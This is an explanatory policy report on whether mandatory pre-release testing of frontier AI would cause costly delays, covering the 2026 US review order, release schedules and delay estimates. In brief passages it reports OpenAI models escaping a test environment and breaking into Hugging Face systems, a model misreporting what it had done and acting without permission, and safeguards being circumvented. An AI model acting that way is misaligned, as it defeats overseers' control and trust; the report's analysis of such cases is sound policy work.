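# The cost of delay from mandatory pre-release testing of frontier AI

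## What does the objection to mandatory AI testing claim?

Mandatory pre-release testing of frontier AI is a proposed legal requirement that an outside body test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before companies can release them. No law in the United States or the European Union requires this at the end of 2026, though the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, have both called for something like it. Opponents most often argue that testing would slow releases in an industry that brings out new models every few months, and that competitors who do not have to wait, above all in China, would catch up.

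A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Its developer is the company that trains and releases it. American state laws count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union applies its strictest rules from a tenth of that, 10^25 operations. Few models meet either threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more were between the two.

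### Who tests these models now

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They run dangerous capability tests, which measure whether a model could give someone serious help in doing harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. They also do red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards.

Some developers also let outside organisations test their models. The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) called this a striking turn for a government that had promised light-touch regulation. CAISI's British counterpart is the UK AI Security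 Institute (UK AISI). Private evaluators include METR, in California, which measures the length of the tasks a model can finish on its own, and Apollo Research, in London, which looks for signs that models deceive the people supervising them.

The government testers have small budgets. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way that argues for a mandate, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. In a December speech, the British intelligence chief Blaise Metreweli compared UK AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI each year (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026). Outside testing is also voluntary in both countries, so a developer can refuse it or stop cooperating after years of doing so. The American executive order of June 2026 on reviewing frontier models kept testing voluntary.

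### What the law requires, and what a mandate would add

The state laws mostly require disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, and state how far outside evaluators took part, no later than the day they release a new frontier model. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), imposes nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027 but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures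 Act*, adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, not whether a particular model is safe to release.

A developer must follow its own framework, so it breaks the law if it promises a certain test before every release and then skips it. But the developer chooses what to promise, and may change the promise as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

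The EU AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report incidents and keep the models secure. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for its own evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers can still do the required evaluation themselves. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified people.

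None of these laws makes a developer wait for someone else's approval. In the three American states, a company could publish a report on launch day showing that its model did badly on a test for dangerous capabilities and still launch it, if its own framework allowed that.

Mandatory testing here means testing that the law requires before a model may be released, done by or for an outside body. A weak form would make the developer hand over the model and wait until the testers finish. A strong form would also require the model to pass, so a model that failed would have to be repaired and tested again, and nobody can say beforehand how long that takes. Sexton wants the strong form, with models that fail kept off the market. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the president lacks the authority to impose vetting alone, so Congress would have to pass the requirement.

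### The four premises

A full recent statement of the objection comes from Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, while the White House was considering a mandatory review. Taken apart, the argument rests on four premises:

1. Testing takes a long time compared with the interval between one model and the next.
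2. The delay imposes real costs on developers and users.
3. Rivals outside the rule keep moving while the tested developer waits.
4. The lead over those rivals is short enough for the lost time to matter.

Castro observes that AI developers often measure their cycles in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. The aircraft figure isn't evidence of how long it takes to find out whether a language model can help build a weapon, and Castro gives no figure for that. Supporters of mandatory testing share the worry about delay, though. Sexton concedes that developers release frontier models on a timescale of months and that government agencies can take years to act.

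Even a long test need not postpone anything. What matters for the objection is the added delay: the time by which a test requirement postpones release beyond the date the developer would otherwise have chosen. Suppose the testers need T weeks with a finished model, and the developer would have held that model for H weeks anyway, to run its own tests and prepare the launch. The added delay is then T − H, or zero if H is the larger. A ten-week test on a model that the company would have kept back for six weeks costs four weeks, and a five-week test costs nothing. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

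Castro groups delays, uncertainty and compliance costs together, but they are distinct. Developers must pay compliance costs, such as staff, paperwork and access arrangements, even when testing adds no delay. Uncertainty can hurt a developer even when the average review is quick, because the developer cannot promise customers a release date it does not know.

Castro argues that rival countries will keep producing frontier models, and that people everywhere can download open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. This is a strong objection to a rule that binds only American companies. Sexton's proposal would cover any developer that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, so a Chinese company selling there would have to wait too, though no such rule can remove a file that is already on the internet. The argument also depends on foreign governments not delaying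 their own developers, and China, for one, screens models before public release.

Of the objection's premises, the one about the lead is the one advocates most often leave without a number. It depends on the capability gap, which is how long the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on comparable tests, and on how a delay affects that gap. If every American model were released four weeks late, released American models would be four weeks behind where they would otherwise be. This loss would not grow with each new model, because every release would move back by the same four weeks. For it to grow, the wait would also have to slow development of the next model, for instance by cutting the revenue that pays for it or depriving engineers of what they learn from users. Opponents of mandatory testing may be right that it does, but that further claim needs its own evidence.

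### Not every version needs China

The argument about losing to China depends on long tests, unconstrained rivals and a short lead, and doesn't require an estimate of lost sales. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contains a commercial version of the argument, that required government tests would slow American developers and put them at a competitive disadvantage. The size of the national lead hardly matters to this version, because a company can lose customers to an untested competitor whether its country is two months or two years ahead.

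Other versions of the objection don't depend on rivals. If a model would help doctors or programmers, each week of delay is a week without that help, and this would be true even if there were only one AI developer. These versions need only the premises about how long the delay lasts and what is lost during it.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that established companies can absorb the cost of pre-release compliance and startups can't, so licensing would protect the established companies. He doesn't mention China, and his argument would apply even if testing caused almost no delay. It is much weaker against a mandate with the state laws' revenue threshold of $500 million, which would exempt most startups. Lyons also doubts that the tests are worth having. He writes that a drug's chemical properties are fixed,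 whereas a language model meets a nearly infinite range of inputs, and that a certificate would give people a false sense of security.

Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, rejected a testing law in December 2026 on the ground that Britain might lose access to models developed overseas, including those it needs for its own defense. According to Business Quarter, he argued that the country buys most of its advanced AI from abroad and the sellers could stay away. They would do so only if they found the British market worth less than the trouble of the test.

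Castro and Lyons accept testing and the delays it sometimes causes, but they want the company to decide whether a release should wait. Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models, and Lyons praises Anthropic for holding back its Mythos model in April 2026 after in-house tests showed that it could identify and exploit software flaws on a large scale.

### How the argument developed, 2023 to 2025

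In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the federal government should license powerful AI models. That October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required frontier developers to share their safety test results with the government.

The first large fight came in California the next year. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, barred them from releasing it if the risk was unreasonable, and required them to be able to shut it down completely. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, so even this bill did not require an outside test. OpenAI opposed it, warning that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the passage of his veto message that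 CSIS quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the public could get a false sense of security.

Wilson (2024) observed in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that by November 2024 "We can't lose to China" had become a stock line among executives and lawmakers who opposed binding rules. She replied that safety testing costs too little, compared with training a model, to slow innovation. This is a good reply about money, but it doesn't settle the question of delay, because an inexpensive test can still take a long time.

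President Trump rescinded Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. According to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, the reasoning was that the duty to share test results threatened to slow innovation and cede the American lead to China. A duty to share results does not by itself make anyone wait, so the order is an odd case for the objection. Also in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, which supported the claim that the American lead was short.

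Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that large incumbents may ask for safety rules to benefit themselves, an earlier form of Lyons's argument about startups. In its March submission to the White House on the coming AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as proof that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and for relief from state laws that, in its view, would help China by burdening American companies. Neither the speech nor the submission included an estimate of how long a test would take.

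State legislators in New York and California made concessions. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE bill required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement because of fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar clause to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. The RAISE bill that passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the duties in the amended law do not include this prohibition.

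### The supporters' reply

Supporters answer that releasing a model untested also carries risks. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, point out that dangers that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, with models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking into outside databases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a similar conclusion from his company's model Mythos. In a June 2026 essay, summarized in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he argues that transparency laws are no longer enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency with the power to block models that fail. Amodei is more persuasive than most supporters because his own company would also have to wait, though Lyons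 would reply that an incumbent can withstand the delay.

A test is worth its delay if the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the chance that it does so, is greater than the weekly cost of waiting multiplied by the number of weeks added. The objection's four premises all concern the cost of waiting, while Lyons's doubts about certification concern the chance that a test prevents anything. Neither side has firm numbers for the harm. Sexton himself calls the catastrophic effects "still theoretical", though he insists that the capabilities, especially in cyber, are not theoretical.

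Sexton's second argument does not depend on catastrophe. He says the United States already stops releases, but without a set procedure. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, faced no comparable restriction. He thinks a required test with known criteria would replace such stoppages with a process developers could plan for. Castro, writing a month before the directive, expected the opposite from the same administration. In Castro's view, if it had held a formal power of approval during its dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, it could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases.

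## How did the objection shape the US review order of 2026?

On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, because he thought it might endanger the American lead over China. Twelve days later he signed almost the same text. The main change was to shorten the maximum period of early government access to a new model from 90 days to 30.

### The May draft

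The order was a response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, then suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him for the suggestion. In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists published a letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release.

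The order cancelled in May was voluntary, though some accounts describe it as mandatory, probably because people close to the president did want a mandate at the time. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the whole draft, which told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for early access and stated that nothing in the section authorized a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) may have added to the confusion. Its source credited David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, with securing a voluntary framework in June "as some pushed to make it mandatory". Some officials may well have pushed for a mandate, but the leaked May text was already voluntary.

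The dispute with industry was mostly about the 90 days. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) report in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that industry officials wanted 14 days instead. OpenAI supported the outline of the order, and Kahn lists Anthropic as a supporter too. These two companies had the most capable hacking models at the time, so they could expect the government to want early access to their models first.

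### The calls to the president

Sacks had left his White House post in March but still advised Trump. According to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of the Washington Post's report, officials briefed him on the draft that week, and he told them he could accept it but wanted a shorter window. He began to object on Wednesday night and called the president on Thursday morning without telling the staff who had worked on the order.

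Unnamed officials gave fairly consistent accounts of what he said. He told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that government review before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. He feared that voluntary review would become compulsory in practice, that a later administration could abuse it, and that it would delay even incremental updates to existing models. Officials who had worked on the draft replied that companies had to share a model at most 90 days before release, that minor updates would not have to wait, and that the order would not bind a future president.

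The last reply is legally correct, but it doesn't remove the worry, because a president who inherits a working review system can make it compulsory more easily than one who has to build it. The point about "up to" is stronger, since a company that gave the government ten days would have been within the draft's terms. It is unclear, though, whether a company would feel free to offer ten days when officials had asked for 90.

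Trump said publicly that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he added (Nextgov, *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, objects that the draft does not support calling the order a blocker, because it would not have required any company to submit anything.

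The roles of Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, are less certain. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credits them, along with Sacks, with persuading the White House to drop the signing. Musk called the claim false. Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, reports that he wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg's call also came after that decision. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* places all the conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which contradicts both denials. The Post reports that Trump spoke to the two men on Thursday afternoon, after announcing the postponement, and only then told his staff that the order could not go forward. If the Post is right, Musk and Zuckerberg did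 not cause the postponement, though they may have made it harder to reverse. The evidence about Sacks is firmer, because Cai and colleagues got it from a senior White House official and two other people.

China may not have been the only reason the White House delayed the order. Four people told Cai and colleagues that it did so partly because several chief executives could not attend the ceremony at short notice, and a source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation".

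### What the signed order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Most of it concerns the government's own computer defenses. Section 3 deals with new models, and apart from small changes of wording and the reduction from 90 days to 30, it matches the May draft. It sets up the following sequence:

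1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners".
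4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The NSA therefore decides which models the order covers, but the order gives no agency the power to decide whether a model may be released. The threshold is also based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

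The order's 30 days run before release to "other" trusted partners, a wording that implies the government is the first such partner. Many reports described the 30 days as a period before public release. If the government has the model for *g* days and the partners then have it for *p* days, the public gets it *g + p* days after the developer hands it over. The order limits *g* to 30 but puts no limit on *p*. The partner stage adds no delay for a company that had already planned staged access, meaning release to a small vetted group first and to the public later, but for a company that had planned to go straight to the public, it could add more delay than the government's review.

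The order specifies no consequence if the government doesn't respond within the 30 days. It requires no verdict, so there is no penalty for a late one and no automatic approval. The developer is free to release the model. But the 30-day limit gives the developer little protection. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company could not use it to resist a request for more time. The same section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic's Fable 5.

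Section 3(c) repeats the May sentence on licensing. Sacks wrote on the day of the signing that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing, preclearance or permitting regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). That slightly overstates the sentence's effect, because it prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for such a regime but doesn't stop them from restricting a release under another law.

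MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) also quotes Sacks's post as saying that the shorter window would let AI labs comply "without delaying new model releases". That can be true only if labs would hold a finished model for about a month anyway, and the contrast with the earlier draft implies that they would not hold it for three months. Sacks gave no evidence for either figure. If he is right, a compulsory 30-day test would not delay releases much either, since the time a test takes doesn't depend on whether the law requires it. An opponent of a mandate who agreed with him would need other grounds, and Sacks had some, above all his fear of an "FDA for AI". A voluntary scheme also has the advantage of letting a company decline the review or cut it short when the timing is bad.

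The law firm Skadden was less sure that the month would add no delay. Its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the month.

Sacks wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to a real step up in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos, and not to an incremental update like the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The order itself has no such exemption. Whether it covers an incremental update depends on where the NSA sets the threshold, which is classified.

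CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* doubts that the order would change much in practice, because the main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review might be too short to find the risks, which is the opposite of Sacks's worry, and that major developers might not take part.

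### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they had met the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with invited companies and told them the White House would not publish it. The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework. The official explained that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified.

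Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose parameters are kept private, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

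Two of these details could make the review cause more delay than the order suggests. A review that starts only when a model is nearly finished overlaps less with the developer's own testing, so it is likely to add more delay. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads the limit on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. If she is right, engineers could use the new model less for a month, including for work on its successor, and the delay could then grow from one model to the next. Neither point is certain while the text remains secret.

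The framework also leaves out open-weight models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once released. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), argues that a voluntary scheme was never suited to models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, and that restricting their use in America is a separate issue. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies. That would be an odd result for an order that Trump had postponed for fear of helping China, though any advantage to Chinese companies is only as large as the delay the order causes American ones.

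Critics of the secrecy mostly worry that it hurts the big labs' American competitors. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarizes the coalition's case as being that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing the rules. This is plausible, because a company that knows the rules can fit a 30-day review into its launch plan, perhaps without any delay, while one that doesn't can't tell whether its model is covered or when to hand it over. Some companies outside the meetings may decline to take part because they know too little, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Nolan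 found smaller and open-source labs worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

The harm to small companies is probably modest for now, because the framework seems likely to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Even insiders who saw the document have little information to plan with. The White House did not let them scan or photograph it, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that they are relying largely on memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

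By then some critics no longer considered the scheme voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". From the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the same charge, citing the government's holds on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written before the framework existed, says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Sacks had predicted in May that voluntary review would turn into something like this. But the government stopped Fable 5 with a power it would have had even without Trump's order.

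The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. That autumn the companies and the White House released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Joint Commitment as a path toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

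Both documents are voluntary, so neither obliges a company to wait for an outside test before it releases a model.

### Did anyone estimate the cost?

The objection influenced the order. It helped to postpone the signing, and the only important change to the text was the one Sacks and the industry had asked for. But none of the participants quoted in the reporting estimated how much money, how many users or how many months of the American lead a delay would lose.

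Trump spoke of the lead without giving its size. Sacks came closer to giving one in remarks that Görgen quotes, predicting that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities "within the next six months". His forecast can't be used to work out how much of those six months a review would take. He concluded from it that America should harden its systems. Early access for the government and infrastructure companies was supposed to help with that, so a short lead is also a reason to want the review.

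Independent observers were no more precise. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing before release was a "reasonable idea" with a potentially "very large cost to innovation and speed of development". In June, after the government's holds, RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could hand Chinese rivals a victory. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the order but called a 90-day window "a real cost in a fast-moving race". They accept that a reasonable person could think the "compounding cost" of slower development outweighs the security gain, but they don't show that the cost compounds.

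Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model were covered and stayed for the full window, the government would have about six models under review at any time with a 90-day window, two with a 30-day window and one with a 14-day window. A small testing staff therefore has a good practical reason, unrelated to China, to prefer a shorter window.

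Supporters of the draft did not estimate how much harm 90 days of early access would prevent, or how much of that benefit would remain with only 30 days. CSIS suggests the final figure was probably a compromise between officials worried about cyberattacks and officials who sympathized with the industry.

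## How often do developers release models, and how long do they already hold them?

Sacks's claim that a 30-day review would not delay new models is true only if companies would hold a finished model for about that long anyway. Release dates are public, but companies say much less about how long they hold a model before releasing it.

### The 2026 release calendar

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model | Days since the developer's previous model in the table |
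|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | – |
| 17 February | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| 19 February | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – |
| 5 March | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | – |
| 16 April | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 58 |
| 23 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 49 |
| 30 June | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 77 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |

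The dates up to April come from three public trackers, *AI Model Release Timeline*, *AI Model Tracker* and *AI News 2026* (2026). Later dates come from Sankrityayan's *July 2026 AI Releases* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI's three intervals average 61 days, or about nine weeks. Anthropic's are harder to summarize because it sells several lines of models and the table leaves out two spring releases, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. With those included, Anthropic released six models in 145 days, an average of one every 29 days. Releases within a single line were further apart, with Opus 4.7 coming 70 days after Opus 4.6. The table has only one Google model, so it gives no interval for Google.

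A 30-day test would therefore last about half of OpenAI's usual interval between releases, and a 90-day test would be longer than every interval in the table. With a 90-day test, OpenAI would often have to submit a new model before testing of the previous one had finished. It could still release as many models as before, provided the testers could work on two at once.

The worry about rivals depends on how often developers release models. Between 5 February and 3 September, Anthropic and Google together released at least seven models, about one every 30 days. At that rate, if OpenAI alone had to wait an extra 30 days, it would on average face one more new competing model at launch. A mandate that covered all three companies would delay Anthropic's and Google's models too, but not necessarily those of other developers. In July, which Sankrityayan calls the busiest month yet for frontier releases,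 two newcomers launched their first models and another developer published the largest open-weight model so far.

### From training to release

Developers start testing a model before it is finished. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the companies' policies provide for tests during training, before release and after release. The most detailed recent account of the steps between training and release is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

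During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in an environment cut off from the internet. It tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before staff start using it for real work, which gives the model access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI uses what it learns from this stage when deciding on release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document, a model has to pass a safety review before each new stage.

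Before public release, OpenAI runs a larger set of safety tests, attacks the safeguards with automated tools and publishes the results in a system card. Outside organisations also test its most capable models. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a release needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

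Developers rarely publish how long each of these steps takes, so the evidence is scattered:

- **GPT-4o (2024).** More than 100 outside red-teamers had versions of the model for several months before release, according to OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They worked on snapshots from different stages of training, so much of their testing cost no time at the end.
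- **GPT-5.6 (2026).** On launch day Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing the model "for months", as Axios reports. About two weeks of that time followed a government request to stagger the release, which Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, described on 26 June. Even so, he must have had some version by about May.
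- **GPT-6 Astra (2026).** OpenAI announced worrying test results on 7 August and released the model 27 days later.

These cases suggest that a large new model exists in testable form for at least a month before its public release, and sometimes much longer. They are weaker evidence of how long developers hold the final version. An early snapshot may lack abilities that the model gains later, and may also lack the safeguards that testers are supposed to attack.

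### How to calculate added delay

The added delay from a required test is

added delay = max(0, E − R)

where E is the date on which the test ends and R is the date on which the developer would otherwise have released the model. If the test starts on the day the developer finishes the model, this gives the same answer as subtracting the planned holding time from the length of the test. Using dates also covers tests that start earlier.

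Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 March for a 30-day test, which ends on 31 March. The test would not delay a launch planned for 10 April, but it would delay one planned for 11 March by 20 days. The developer could avoid that delay by handing the model over on 9 February, but the testers would then see a less finished version.

Astra gives a rough example. A 30-day test that began on 7 August, when OpenAI announced its concern, would have ended on 6 September. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, so the test would have delayed the release by three days. OpenAI already planned some outside testing, and said on 7 August that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

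The formula is hard to apply because R is a hypothetical date. Only the developer knows it, and a developer that opposes a mandate has a reason to give an early one. R also depends on things other than safety, such as computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that can't yet serve a model to its customers may have to postpone the launch whether or not anyone is testing the model.

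If the law also requires the model to pass, E becomes the end of the last repeat test, after any faults are repaired. But if the developer would have found and repaired the same faults without the law, it would have launched later anyway. The added delay is then only the difference between that later launch date and the launch date under the law.

### Astra in August

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of the training of its model Astra. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but in early August OpenAI concluded from its own tests that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many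 well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, so OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules.

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. It was also still holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at the critical level, but it judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests for forbidden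 hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the strongest version of GPT-5.6.

The launch two days later was gradual. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first so that they would have time to fix their vulnerabilities.

OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks", but it had not announced a launch date against which to measure the delay. The slowdown is also hard to see in the release dates. Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, which came out 77 days after GPT-5.5. The government's request distorts both intervals. If GPT-5.6 had come out on 26 June, they would have been 64 and 69 days. OpenAI could therefore slow down for several weeks and still release models at roughly its usual pace, although Astra might have come out unusually fast without the slowdown.

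Much of this time was spent rebuilding the networks in which OpenAI trains its models rather than testing. The halt to the large training run affected future versions of Astra, not the one released in September. Pausing training can slow the next generation, but testing a finished model need not if the company can keep training others in the meantime.

### GPT-6.1 Astra in September

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, only four to eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*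 (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised these concerns during internal testing. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later, more capable models instead of repairing this one.

A required test would have added no delay here, because OpenAI cancelled the release. Castro and Lyons could fairly cite the case, since the company dropped a nearly finished product when no law required it to. A government test might not have found the problem, because the tests in Trump's June order measure cyber capabilities, and neither fault Jain described is one.

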